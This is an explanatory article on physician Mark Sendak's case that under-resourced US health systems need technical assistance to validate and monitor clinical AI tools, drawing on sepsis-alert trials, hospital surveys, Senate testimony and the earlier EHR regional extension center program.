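# Mark Sendak's argument that under-resourced health systems need technical assistance to use AI safely

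## Who Mark Sendak is and what he says poorer health systems lack

Mark Sendak is a physician and data scientist who has spent more than a decade building artificial intelligence (AI) tools for hospitals. He argues that most clinics and hospitals in the United States cannot yet use such tools safely on their own, and that government should pay for technical assistance before it imposes rules on them, or at least at the same time. Technical assistance means experts working alongside a provider as it chooses, tests, installs and monitors a tool, not just written guidance or money. It is for under-resourced health systems, meaning clinics, hospitals or groups of them that lack the money, specialist staff or data systems to manage AI themselves. Sendak usually calls them "low-resource settings".

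Sendak came to Duke University in North Carolina as a medical student and stayed to lead data science at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Finance Committee in 2024, he wrote that the institute's team had developed and introduced more than 20 AI tools for patient care since 2013. He also wrote that a mentor asked him in 2018 how to get AI "out of the ivory tower". Three years later he helped launch the Health AI Partnership, a collaboration of health care organizations, based at Duke, that develops and shares practices for using AI. In 2025 he founded a company, Vega Health. A speaker biography from NCQA, which accredits health plans, describes the company as offering health systems a marketplace of AI tools, with services to install, evaluate and monitor them. Sendak therefore now sells some of the help he says providers need, though he was making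 the argument before he founded the company.

### What safe use of one tool involves

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognize early, and patients do better when they get antibiotics quickly. A sepsis prediction tool calculates a risk score from the vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses already in the electronic health record (EHR), the software a provider uses to keep patient records. It alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

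MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, already had such a tool from Epic, the company that makes its EHR. More than 100 institutions were using it. Epic had tested it on about 405,000 patient encounters, but MetroHealth could not tell from those tests how it would perform in its own emergency department. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes what the hospital did next. Yasir Tarabichi, a lung and critical care physician who also directs research informatics there, sat on a ten-person committee with colleagues from quality, infectious disease, pharmacy, emergency medicine and informatics.

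The committee began with a silent trial, in which the tool ran on live data for nine months without showing clinicians its output. The trial also served as local validation, which tests a tool on an organization's own patients before anyone relies on it. At the proposed threshold, the tool would have flagged 1,644 emergency visits, fewer than 12 a day. Among patients with suspected infection, it flagged 89.5% of those who went on to die or to spend three days in intensive care. Of the patients it flagged, 27% had such an outcome, so most alerts would have been false alarms by that measure. In 53.6% of cases the alert came before the antibiotics, so it could have led to earlier treatment.

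An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. The committee put a flag without a score on the screen that emergency staff already used to track patients. It also had the EHR notify pharmacists, who could get antibiotics to patients faster. Staff agreed on a standard response to sepsis and learned it before the launch. Afterwards the team met every two weeks to go through automated reports, and reviewed patient charts where needed. This monitoring has no natural end, because a tool's accuracy can drift as patients and clinical habits change. Tarabichi says the whole effort took two years.

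The alert seems to have helped. MetroHealth randomly assigned emergency patients so that staff saw the alert for some and not others. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, report on 598 of them. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Over the following 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

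Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Tarabichi and last author Sendak, draw on this trial in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*. They write that the same AI tool, with workflows adapted to the local setting, reduced sepsis deaths in one place and was ineffective in another. The two trials they cite do not support that. At MetroHealth, 4.6% of patients in the alert group died in hospital, compared with 8.0% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

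The second trial, at an academic medical center, tested a different tool, which sent a text page to nurses and doctors when a patient met fixed criteria. Its 1,123 patients were on ordinary wards, not in the emergency department. The main measure was whether doctors ordered new antibiotics within three hours, which they did for 35% of patients with the alert and 37% without. About two-thirds of the patients were already on antibiotics when the alert fired, and the hospital stopped the randomization far short of the planned 3,000. The result was null even though the hospital had done local work to prepare, including training its staff and writing a protocol for responding.

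A closer comparison comes from the University of Michigan. Researchers there looked back at sepsis cases in their own health system and found that Epic's model would have missed many patients while generating a large number of alerts, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. MetroHealth studied the same product, but it measured whether clinicians do better with the model, while Michigan measured how well the model predicts. Together the two studies give a good reason to test a tool locally, but they do not show that local preparation explains their different results.

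### The people it takes, and who has them

Gulamali and colleagues list five kinds of expertise that a provider needs on its core team:

- a project manager, who keeps the work on schedule and coordinates everyone else
- an IT team, which connects the tool to the EHR and extracts the data for testing
- an analytics team, which evaluates the tool before, during and after its introduction and watches for drift
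- a clinical champion, who judges whether the tool meets a real need and wins over the colleagues who will use it
- a senior executive, who decides whether the problem deserves priority and finds the budget

Technical assistance could bring in some of these people from a professional firm or a more experienced health system.

By contrast, Sendak's testimony describes typical providers as having exhausted clinicians and very thin or negative margins, and as depending entirely on their EHR vendor for technical expertise. He gave an example in an interview with Bobby Guelich, chief executive of the company Elion (Guelich, 2025, *Closing the Digital Divide with Mark Sendak*). The Health AI Partnership had shared a form on which AI vendors disclose facts about their products. One federally qualified health center (a community clinic that receives federal funds to provide primary care in an underserved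 area) replied that it could ask a vendor the questions, but "I don't even know what the answers mean." Sendak said that richer institutions can understand the answers but struggle to put a tool into practice.

MetroHealth is a safety-net provider, meaning it mainly serves patients who are poor, uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. MetroHealth says two-thirds of its patients have no insurance or rely on Medicare or Medicaid. But it is also an academic medical center with more than 600 doctors and its own informatics specialists. Health systems that serve poor patients often, but not always, lack the capacity to manage AI, and Sendak's argument is about that lack of capacity.

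"Digital divide" usually refers to the gap between people who have internet access and people who do not. Gulamali and colleagues extend the term to organizations. Their AI digital divide separates providers that can use AI safely and well from those that lack the staff, money, procedures or data systems to do so. Some of the divide is still in basic equipment. In 2021, more than 20% of office-based practices had not adopted an EHR that met the 2015 federal certification standard, and many AI tools depend on one.

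An under-resourced provider can be harmed in two ways. It may go without tools that would help its patients and staff, or it may install tools that nobody has tested on its patients, which exposes it to false alarms, biased predictions and legal liability. A policy that forbids untested tools reduces the second harm but may increase the first.

Sendak wants the full procedure only for some AI tools. He told Guelich that models that predict whether a patient has a condition need local testing at every new site, and monitoring after that. He is less strict about AI scribes, which draft visit notes from a recording. His wife, a pediatrician, uses one and spends less of her evening on paperwork, and he counts that as evidence even without a formal evaluation.

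### How wide the gap is

The most-cited numbers on testing come from a study by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, they used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey that 2,425 hospitals answered. About 65% used predictive models. Of those users, 61% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as errors that fall more heavily on one racial group. Gulamali and colleagues mistakenly give the 61% and 44% as shares of all hospitals. Roughly 40% of all hospitals both used models and tested most of them for accuracy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, testing was more common at hospitals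 that had higher margins, belonged to multi-hospital systems or had built models themselves.

In a September 2025 data brief, ONC, the federal office for health information technology, compared the 2023 survey with the 2024 one. The share of AI-using hospitals that tested most or all of their predictive models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, but it did not rise among independent hospitals. (ONC's 2023 figure for accuracy differs slightly from Nong's.)

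| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI, 2024 | Tests most or all models for accuracy, 2023 | Same, 2024 | Tests most or all for bias, 2024 | Monitors most or all, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 57% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 65% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
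| All others | 80% | 63% | 74% | 60% | 61% |

All the columns after the first count only hospitals that use predictive AI. Combining them with the first column separates the harm of having no AI from the harm of using it untested. In 2024, 63% of independent hospitals used no predictive AI, compared with 14% of system members. About 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members used it without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy. Because fewer independent hospitals use AI, those that do are much more likely to leave it untested, but the larger difference between the groups is that most independent hospitals use none.

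These are self-reports from about half of the hospitals surveyed. The question also covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could count tests its parent system had run on other patients. That probably makes hospitals in health systems look better than they are.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025 used some form of AI. Predictive AI was in use at 69% of them. Generative AI, which produces text and includes the scribes, was in use at 77%, more than double the rate a year before. With other characteristics held constant, hospitals that belonged to a system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Hospitals with the highest operating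 margins were also ahead on both. Rural location alone made no measurable difference. Critical access hospitals trailed by 8 points on predictive AI but showed no significant lag on generative AI, and Richwine and colleagues suggest that the divide in adoption may be starting to narrow. Their study did not cover testing. If poorer hospitals are catching up on adoption but not on evaluation, the harm from going without AI is shrinking while the harm from using it without adequate testing is growing.

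Hospitals also skip the tests for reasons other than lack of capacity. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong's team mentions cost, missing technical skill, a tendency to underestimate the harm, the lack of any financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires testing. Technical assistance would help with the first two, while the others look more like arguments for rules or payment.

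Sendak told Guelich he would "confidently guess" that 90% of the country's hospitals and federally qualified health centers are "flying blind" when they buy and govern AI. That is hard to reconcile with the 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 that said they had tested at least some of it for accuracy. His estimate may be more accurate for community clinics, which the hospital surveys don't cover.

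The evidence about smaller providers is mostly testimony. In February 2023 the Health AI Partnership brought together 77 people, from its ten member organizations and several partners, to work out how a provider should judge whether a new AI tool will worsen health inequities. They worked through real cases, including a model that NewYork-Presbyterian had built to predict postpartum depression. The workshop contributed to a procedure called Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle, or HEAAL. In *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded that such a rigorous assessment could require more staff, skills and data systems than most providers have. The paper does not estimate the cost of the work, and the participating organizations had already joined an AI collaborative, so this conclusion is a judgment based on experience rather than a measurement.

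Forty-five safety-net leaders in California described similar problems in three focus groups held by the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) and the state's health agency between August and October 2024. They cited unaffordable prices, a lack of expert staff to oversee AI, and uncertainty about who would be liable for its mistakes. Some had put AI off while they fixed more basic systems, but organizations with simpler structures felt freer to take risks with it. One small group of community health workers found no commercial product that suited its needs, so it built its own generative AI tools.

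## What he told the Senate in 2024, and the dispute over rules and central testing

On February 8, 2024, Sendak was one of five witnesses at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on AI in health care. The others came from Stanford, Berkeley, the University of Chicago and Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company. The committee has jurisdiction over Medicaid and Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, so it can influence what hospitals must do to receive federal payment.

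Much of the discussion was about "guardrails", meaning rules and standards for using AI safely. Sendak did not oppose them. He said the Health AI Partnership had already developed some, and that Medicare could require hospitals to adopt them. But guardrails, he said, "only serve the few organizations that are already on the AI adoption highway". Most others needed an on-ramp, and he asked Congress to pay for three things:

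- technical assistance, through a national network in which experienced organizations help those with fewer resources
- technology infrastructure, separate from the EHR, on which a provider could test many AI tools at once and keep monitoring them
- training for clinical, technical and operational leaders, so that they know enough to govern AI in their own organizations

Congress had done something similar before, he said, when it funded EHRs along with 62 regional extension centers to help providers install them.

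When Senator Tom Carper asked which practices the committee should encourage, Sendak described the Partnership's experience. It had begun by writing free guides. Its team interviewed close to 90 people in health care organizations, identified eight points at which an organization has to make a decision about an AI tool, and wrote instructions for 31 tasks. Sendak still thought the guides were good, but he had found them useful only to organizations with "people who have time" and enough background knowledge. Duke's approach, a permanent staff of engineers and data scientists, works, but he said it was not an investment every organization "can or should make", so the remaining option was hands-on help.

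He gave no figures on who had used the guides, so this is one leader's account of why they fell short. His account also casts doubt on his third request, for training, because staff need time to take a course just as they need time to use a guide. Training probably won't achieve much at the poorest providers without extra staff or technical assistance.

Some Republicans liked this part of his case. In *Crapo Statement at Hearing on AI in Health Care*, Mike Crapo, the committee's senior Republican, preferred technical assistance for poorer and rural providers to a "top-down approach", but he did not propose new money for that assistance. Senator John Thune wrote to Sendak that a bill of his own supported the same kind of network.

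### The market failure

Sendak told the committee that without public investment in infrastructure, "a market failure" would keep preventing AI developers from selling their products efficiently. He had made this argument in 2022 in the health news outlet STAT, with the legal scholar Nicholson Price and his Duke colleague Suresh Balu. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024) explain in *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”* that hospitals customize their EHRs heavily, so a developer has to redo much of the work of preparing and connecting the data at each new site. The EHR vendor's own tools already run on its system, so a hospital has a reason to choose them even if a competitor's are more accurate, and the better product doesn't spread. Shared infrastructure that put data from different EHRs into a common form would make each additional tool cheaper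 to install.

The size of the problem is uncertain. In their comment, Sendak and his co-authors estimate that installing one model at one institution costs nearly $220,000, and that repeating the work at every US hospital would cost nearly $40 million. They do not reconcile the two figures. At $220,000 each, $40 million would pay for about 180 installations, and covering the country's roughly 6,200 hospitals would cost almost $1.4 billion unless later installations were far cheaper than the first. They also write that EHR vendors' tools "often perform poorly", but they cite only one study, of the same Epic sepsis model that sped up antibiotics at MetroHealth.

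The way hospitals are paid can also discourage them from using AI tools, even if installation becomes cheaper. Sendak wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley that when insurers pay a fee for each service, medical complications can bring in revenue, so a hospital may lose money on a tool that prevents them. Many of Duke's early tools served patients in an accountable care organization, a group of providers that keeps part of any savings it makes for Medicare. Sendak told Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that preventing complications earned the organization money, which it used to pay for the technology and specialists' time.

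### Who should do the testing

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, agreed that most providers lack a robust way to review AI tools and need help. She wanted Congress to fund a network of assurance laboratories, outside bodies that would develop standards and test tools for providers that cannot do it themselves. Medicare could also require hospitals to have a plan for vetting each tool before use and monitoring it afterwards. She opposed writing detailed standards into law, because the field moves too fast, and asked for a process for experts to agree on them. They did not yet agree on how to check algorithms for equity. Sendak told the hearing that when the Partnership asked ten organizations how they do this, it got different answers.

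Mello wanted to keep part of the review local because a provider can best see how its own staff will work with a tool. Developers assume, for example, that doctors will carefully edit AI-drafted messages to patients, but busy doctors may not. As for the more technical work, she told Grassley in a written answer that it is "not realistic" to expect small rural facilities to develop much AI expertise soon, "even with financial help".

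Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, asked the witnesses who could check all these AI tools. Mello suggested assurance laboratories. Sendak said that computer testing by a third party is "necessary but not sufficient", because hospitals differ, and that every organization needs to be able to govern AI locally. Cassidy said that seemed impossible. Sendak started to reply that hospitals already govern their own quality of care, but Cassidy told him "the small little rural hospital isn't going to do it" and turned to the next witness.

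In his fuller written answer to Thune, Sendak said that a tool's performance depends on a site's computer systems, its way of working, its patients and the diseases common in the area, and that it can change after installation. Thousands of providers therefore need to test and monitor a growing number of tools. He argued that central testing "does not scale" and that tight central control over which products reach the market would slow innovation. He preferred a network of experienced organizations, or hubs, that would help the others and try different methods in parallel.

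This answers part of Cassidy's objection, because a hub could run the analysis and a rural hospital would not have to hire data scientists. Sendak also has evidence that one central test is not enough. *The potential for artificial intelligence to transform healthcare* (2024), which collects the views of international health leaders, cites several studies in which Epic's sepsis model performed differently across locations and got worse over time.

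But someone at the hospital must still review the results and decide whether to keep using the tool, and do so for years. A hub can lend a hospital analysts, but it can't supply more patients for evaluating the tool. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (2025), a review of published studies, lists small samples among the particular difficulties that rural facilities face in evaluating AI. MetroHealth's silent trial produced 1,644 alerts in nine months. A hospital a twentieth of the size would get about 82. If 27% of those patients went on to die or spend three days in intensive care, as at MetroHealth, the hospital could say only that the tool's real hit rate was probably between 17% and 37%. A comparison between racial groups would be even less certain. Small hospitals could pool their results, but the pooled figure might not be right for any one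 of them.

His claim about scale is weaker, because it applies to a laboratory that tries to check every tool at every hospital, which Mello did not propose. Her laboratories would test a tool on behalf of many hospitals, which takes far fewer tests than having each hospital repeat them. Both witnesses wanted outside testing and local review, but they differed over how much of the testing for accuracy and bias a small hospital should do itself. *Misaligned by design* (2026), on AI in Nordic and European primary care, proposes a middle course in which existing medicines agencies, device certifiers and research networks would act as regional testing centers, close to the local language and patients.

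Another witness, the Berkeley physician and researcher Ziad Obermeyer, described a fault that local testing could easily miss. Health systems were using an algorithm to choose patients for extra help with chronic illness. Its developers meant it to find the people with the greatest health needs but built it to predict costs. Black patients, rural patients and others who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick people who get it easily, so the algorithm ranked them too low. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so a hospital that checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. One outside team discovered the problem, which affected every site that used the algorithm this way. Obermeyer said that in 2019 algorithms of this type were influencing decisions about roughly 150 million patients a year, and that he had seen no evidence that they had been withdrawn.

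The laboratories have since met political opposition. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose backers include Duke Health, had certified two of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Republicans objected early. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that in May 2024 Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would gain control over its own oversight. A month later, Republican lawmakers questioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its part in the plan and complained about the involvement of Google and Microsoft, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. After the change of administration, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill,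 and the head of the FDA, Marty Makary, wrote in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". CHAI has scrapped the plan.

That takes away the federal money Mello had called crucial, but it is weak evidence about whether central testing works. Some central testing can continue without federal support. Dandelion Health, a company Obermeyer co-founded, offered in 2024 to test developers' algorithms for free on a national data set, using philanthropic funding.

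### Rules first or capacity first

In 2024 Senator Ron Wyden, the committee's chairman, asked Sendak in writing what rules AI companies should follow and what to expect of providers. Sendak answered that companies should disclose how they built a tool and what data they used, collect and publish reports of harm, and give providers the assistance and infrastructure to test the tool. Providers should test each tool on past data, run a silent trial, monitor the tool once it is in use, audit it periodically and publish some of the results. He added that "market incentives" had to help providers buy the necessary systems. When Wyden asked about child welfare agencies, Sendak said Congress should require the tests, including the silent trial, but he did not say that the agencies should get help first.

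He, Gulamali and Balu also favored rules in a comment they published a month after the hearing. They suggested that hospital accreditors and federal certification of health software could make sure providers validate AI tools before using them.

By October 2025 the emphasis had changed. Gulamali and colleagues, with Sendak as last author, contrast a "compliance-first approach" with a "capacity building-first approach". They argue that if regulators start by requiring local validation, poorer providers will be unable to do it and so unable to use AI, whereas if government builds capacity first, those providers will be able to do both. They conclude that providers in general can take on complex compliance duties only after significant investment. But they also ask for "accompanying investment", which would allow rules and help to be introduced at the same time. The paper has more than 40 authors,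 including people from law firms and from Epic, so the wording may not be exactly Sendak's.

The full argument for putting capacity first needs six premises:

1. The performance of an AI tool differs between sites and changes over time.
2. A provider therefore has to validate and monitor its tools locally, whatever an outside laboratory has found.
3. Under-resourced providers lack the staff, money and data systems to do this.
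4. If the law requires local validation before they get help, they will go without AI.
5. If they get technical assistance first, they will be able to validate AI tools and use them safely.
6. Patients lose more when a provider goes without AI than when it uses AI for a time with no duty to test it.

The paper does not state the last one, but the conclusion depends on it.

The studies of Epic's sepsis model support the claim that performance varies. Price (2022), in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, expects AI to behave differently in poorly resourced settings than in the well-resourced hospitals where it is developed. The claim fits predictive models best. Sendak is less strict about testing AI scribes, so his argument covers only part of what hospitals are now buying.

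Even for predictive models, providers don't necessarily have to do all the testing themselves. A bad design choice, like the one Obermeyer found, is the same everywhere, so one outside test can catch it for everyone. Local checks are better for showing whether staff act on a tool's output or whether its accuracy has dropped.

Many poorer providers lack the capacity to test AI, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) notes that hospitals in deprived areas evaluate their models less often than others. But most critical access hospitals with predictive AI report testing it for accuracy.

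The claim that testing rules would shut these providers out is a prediction, and Gulamali and colleagues give no example of a provider that gave up AI because of such a rule. The state laws they list are mostly about disclosure, privacy and discrimination. Colorado's, which calls for impact assessments of high-risk systems, comes closest to a testing requirement. A small hospital might comply by sharing the work with nearby hospitals or buying only from vendors that help with the tests. Rules can also create capacity, and Mello's example was the Common Rule, the federal regulations that made research institutions invest in ethical review of studies on people.

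It is also unproven that assistance would lead to safe use. Gulamali and colleagues rely on earlier programs for other technologies and on a pilot that had no published results when they wrote. They acknowledge that they need to learn more about how such a network should operate.

The sixth premise is the hardest to defend. Providers are buying AI before they can test it, so postponing the duty to test leaves patients exposed to untested tools. If the duty came last for safety-net providers, their patients would be exposed the longest. Whether patients are worse off with an untested tool or without it depends on the tool. A hospital that turns down an untested sepsis alert still has doctors and nurses watching for sepsis, but a clinic with no eye specialist nearby may have no other way to screen diabetic patients for eye damage.

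Sendak's 2024 position deals with this better than the 2025 paper does. It allows closer scrutiny of high-risk uses and lets Medicare impose duties right away on organizations that can already meet them, while other providers get help.

Regulators could also put more of the duty on vendors, an approach Sendak partly supports. He told Wyden that companies should say how well a tool must perform before a provider moves from one stage of testing to the next. According to the 2025 paper, vendors should take on some of the work of evaluating and monitoring their products "through service contracts". A vendor can spread the cost over all its customers, and it knows the product better than a clinic does. Sendak also told Senator Mark Warner that disclosure is compatible with selling a product, since companies have licensed algorithms from Duke even though his team publishes fact labels for them.

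But a vendor that grades its own tool has an interest in the result, which is why Obermeyer wanted tests on independent data. The EHR vendor is often the company best placed to run tests inside a hospital's EHR, but Sendak thinks hospitals already depend too much on EHR vendors. A service contract protects a clinic only if somebody there can tell whether the vendor is keeping to it. The community clinic that told the Partnership it could not understand a vendor's answers would still need help checking this.

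## The federal programs he takes as a model

Small medical practices needed similar help when they bought their first electronic health record systems, and a federal program paid people to provide it. Sendak cited the program to the Senate as a precedent, and Gulamali and colleagues base much of their plan for AI on it.

### Money and help for electronic records

In 2008 only 13% of doctors in outpatient practice and 8% of hospitals had even a basic EHR, according to Lynch, Kendall and colleagues (2014), in *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program*. The next year Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which offered them money to switch. American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016), which ONC commissioned, puts the maximum per doctor at $44,000 over five years from Medicare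 or $63,750 over six years from Medicaid. To earn the full amount, doctors had to use a certified EHR in specified ways, known as "meaningful use". In 2012 the first stage consisted of 15 required tasks, such as prescribing electronically and checking for drug interactions, plus five from a list of ten. Hospitals could earn payments too, and doctors who did not comply could expect penalties later.

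Small, rural and non-teaching hospitals still lagged. Rural providers had less money for the software, found it hard to hire and keep IT staff, and often had poor local infrastructure, according to *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records*. The regional extension centers and the incentive payments both came out of the 2009 act, and ONC awarded the centers' first grants in February 2010, before the payments began. Gulamali and colleagues, however, describe the centers as the government's answer to the lag. The actual timing supports offering help early, but the precedent doesn't support building capacity before setting standards, because the payments depended on meeting standards from the start.

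ONC borrowed the idea from agriculture, where publicly funded advisers have brought new methods to farmers for more than a century. It signed 62 agreements with 60 local organizations, including universities and networks of health centers. The organizations were to focus on small primary care practices, community health centers, rural clinics and critical access hospitals.

More than 90% of the centers helped practices assess their needs, choose an EHR, deal with the vendor, reorganize their work around the software, handle privacy and security law, and qualify for the payments. Only about half helped install the software or train staff on it, which vendors usually did. Most of the help was face to face, and advisers typically checked in at least every two weeks. One adviser described the method as "general pressure relentlessly applied". Two-thirds of the centers charged nothing. Louisiana's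 charged between $500 and $3,500, depending on the size of the practice and whether it already had an EHR.

The centers had the least success with vendors. Some certified products could not produce the reports that doctors needed to qualify for payment. Some vendors charged extra for essential functions, and a few practices had to replace their EHR and start again. Many vendors ignored the centers' attempts to work with them, and the evaluators found no approach that reliably solved the problem. An AI network could have the same difficulty, since poorer providers depend heavily on their EHR vendors.

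### What the 89% and 58% compare

According to Gulamali and colleagues, 89% of doctors who had joined a center had adopted all or part of an EHR by 2014, compared with 58% of those who had not. They take this as proof that payments alone could not spread EHRs to every kind of provider.

The numbers come from the 2016 evaluation. American Institutes for Research matched primary care doctors who had enrolled with a center to others who had not, based on observable characteristics. It sent a questionnaire to 4,638 of them, and half replied. The 89% and 58% are based on 950 doctors, all in small practices or in larger ones where at least 30% of patients were on Medicaid or uninsured. The evaluators excluded doctors who had an EHR before 2010 or before joining a center, and adjusted for remaining differences such as the share of patients on Medicare.

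But the doctors had chosen whether to join. Those who had already decided to buy an EHR had more reason to enroll than those who meant to keep paper charts until retirement. Matching on observable characteristics may not correct for that, and the survey had no question for the others about why they had stayed out. The centers also had a reason to recruit willing doctors, because most of their funding depended on how many doctors enrolled, adopted an EHR and reached meaningful use.

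The incentive payments also complicate the comparison. Both groups could earn them, but 68% of participants did, compared with 12% of non-participants. Many doctors joined a center mainly to qualify for the payments, so part of the 31-point gap may reflect participants' stronger interest in the money. No group in the study received help without the offer of payment.

Many non-participants also received help. Among those who had an EHR and answered a follow-up survey, 89% had received help from their vendor and 32% from a local hospital or health system. A quarter reported help from a regional center or its affiliates, compared with only 46% of participants. Some participants may not have recognized the center's name, since many centers worked through subcontractors, and others may have received little help.

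The evaluators tried to remove the effect of self-selection with an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences whether a doctor joins a center but affects EHR adoption in no other way. They used the numbers of teaching physicians and of hospitals affiliated with medical schools in each county. With this method, the estimated odds of adoption were 10.2 times as high for participants as for nonparticipants, up from 6.5 times in the main analysis, though the margin of error ran from 4.5 to 22.8. The possibility that teaching hospitals themselves help nearby doctors with EHRs weakens this check. The centers probably did raise adoption, because the gap is large and held up in enough checks, but how much of the gap they caused is unknown.

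Lynch and colleagues, who all worked at ONC, provide better evidence of the program's reach. By June 2013 the centers had enrolled nearly 134,000 primary care providers, or 44% of the national total. They were working with 83% of federally qualified health centers and similar clinics, and with 78% of critical access hospitals. The study has no comparison group, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the centers' effect from that of the payments. EHR use was rising anyway. By 2014 nearly all hospitals and about three-quarters of doctors had certified systems, according to ONC's *Regional Extension Centers*.

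Their figures also show a gap between having an EHR and using it as intended. At federally qualified health centers, 92% of enrolled providers had a working EHR, but only 38% had demonstrated meaningful use. In small private practices, the figures were 84% and 52%. Delays in some states' Medicaid payments may explain part of the difference, but adoption rates alone would have made the health centers look more successful than the private practices.

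### Whether the help improved care

A study of a New York City program, a forerunner of the regional centers, comes closer to isolating the effect of assistance. Researchers from Weill Cornell Medical College and the city's health department looked at 3,300 doctors at 600 practices in underserved neighborhoods. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: EHRs plus technical assistance needed to improve quality of care* reports that doctors who used EHRs with little or no technical support showed no improvement in quality of care. Those who received at least eight technical assistance visits improved more, on measures such as breast cancer screening. Healthcare Innovation's *EHRs with Technical Assistance Can Improve Patient Care in NYC* quotes the lead author, Andrew Ryan, as concluding that EHRs can improve quality "but not in isolation".

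The study did not assign the visits at random, so practices that accepted eight visits may also have been keener to improve. Even so, the study supports Sendak's argument better than the adoption figures do, because it measures care and suggests that a brief introduction to the software is not enough. *Sustained Improvement in Clinical Preventive Service Delivery Among Independent Primary Care Practices* found gains over two years, including better blood pressure control, at 151 New York practices that had help from the same program. Those trends cannot show how the practices would have done without that help.

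### When the grants ended

The regional centers cost about $720 million, or roughly $5,400 for each provider enrolled by mid-2013. The grants were for four years. After extensions, the last were due to end by January 2016, though Arizona's center stayed open until that June. In December 2013, 85% of the centers expected to continue without federal money, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Survey: 85% of RECs Expect to Continue Operations Without Federal Funds*. The 2016 evaluation found that only 36% had secured funding to do so. The centers' leaders doubted that practices would pay, and staff were already leaving for large hospitals and vendors.

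Arizona's center had helped more than 3,200 providers with $11.5 million in grants, according to Contexture's *Arizona REC Winding Down and Will Close June 5, 2016* (2016). Health Data Management's *Regional extension centers help providers prep for MACRA* describes how Georgia's center, along with centers in Florida and the Carolinas, found new federal work as a subcontractor in a program that helped small practices with changes to Medicare payment.

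Practices still needed help after they installed electronic health records (EHRs). Becker's Hospital Review's *For MU maintenance, rural practices fall on short end of ‘digital divide’* reports that researchers who interviewed IT specialists and studied three federally qualified health centers in Michigan found that rural practices risked falling behind on upkeep. Health Data Management's *Low-Resource Practices Face Meaningful Use Challenges* adds that practices outside larger systems lacked the expertise, money and bargaining power to sustain meaningful use. *Primary Care Practices’ Ability to Report Electronic Clinical Quality Measures* found that nearly all of the small and medium-sized practices in a heart health project had certified EHRs but could not readily use them to track the quality of their care. A provider in that position would also struggle to monitor an AI tool.

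The effects of outside support can also fade. *Implementation and adoption of a health insurance support tool* describes a trial in community health centers where such support increased the use of a new EHR feature at first, but use declined after the support ended.

### Telehealth and Project ECHO

Gulamali and colleagues also cite telehealth. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency for care in underserved areas, funded 12 regional and two national resource centers to help providers adopt it. HRSA also supported two centers of excellence, in South Carolina and Mississippi, with $600,000 in the first year and $16.25 million over five years. The share of physicians whose practices offered telehealth rose from 25.1% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2022.

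The authors credit the rise to professional support, investment in broadband and wider Medicare payment. But the pandemic gave practices everywhere an urgent reason to see patients remotely, so the figures are weak evidence of what the centers contributed. They are also national averages, so they don't show whether rural and poorer practices caught up.

In their 2024 paper, Sendak and colleagues used Project ECHO as an example of spreading scarce expertise. The program gives clinicians in rural areas and prisons access to specialist knowledge so that they can manage chronic diseases themselves. In such cases, the authors write, best practice is clear but experts are few. Where best practice is unclear, organizations have to pool their experience to develop it. AI presents both problems. An experienced hospital can teach another how to run a silent trial, but experts have not yet agreed on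 how to check a tool for equity.

### How the AI network would work

In the proposed hub-and-spoke network, the providers that get help, or spokes, could include community hospitals, critical access hospitals, federally qualified health centers and clinics of the Indian Health Service. Gulamali and colleagues suggest several kinds of hub:

- health systems that have already introduced AI tools
- technology companies, which would supply software for testing and monitoring
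- insurers, which could identify valuable uses and help pay for them
- law, consulting and data science firms
- universities and professional societies, which would mainly train people

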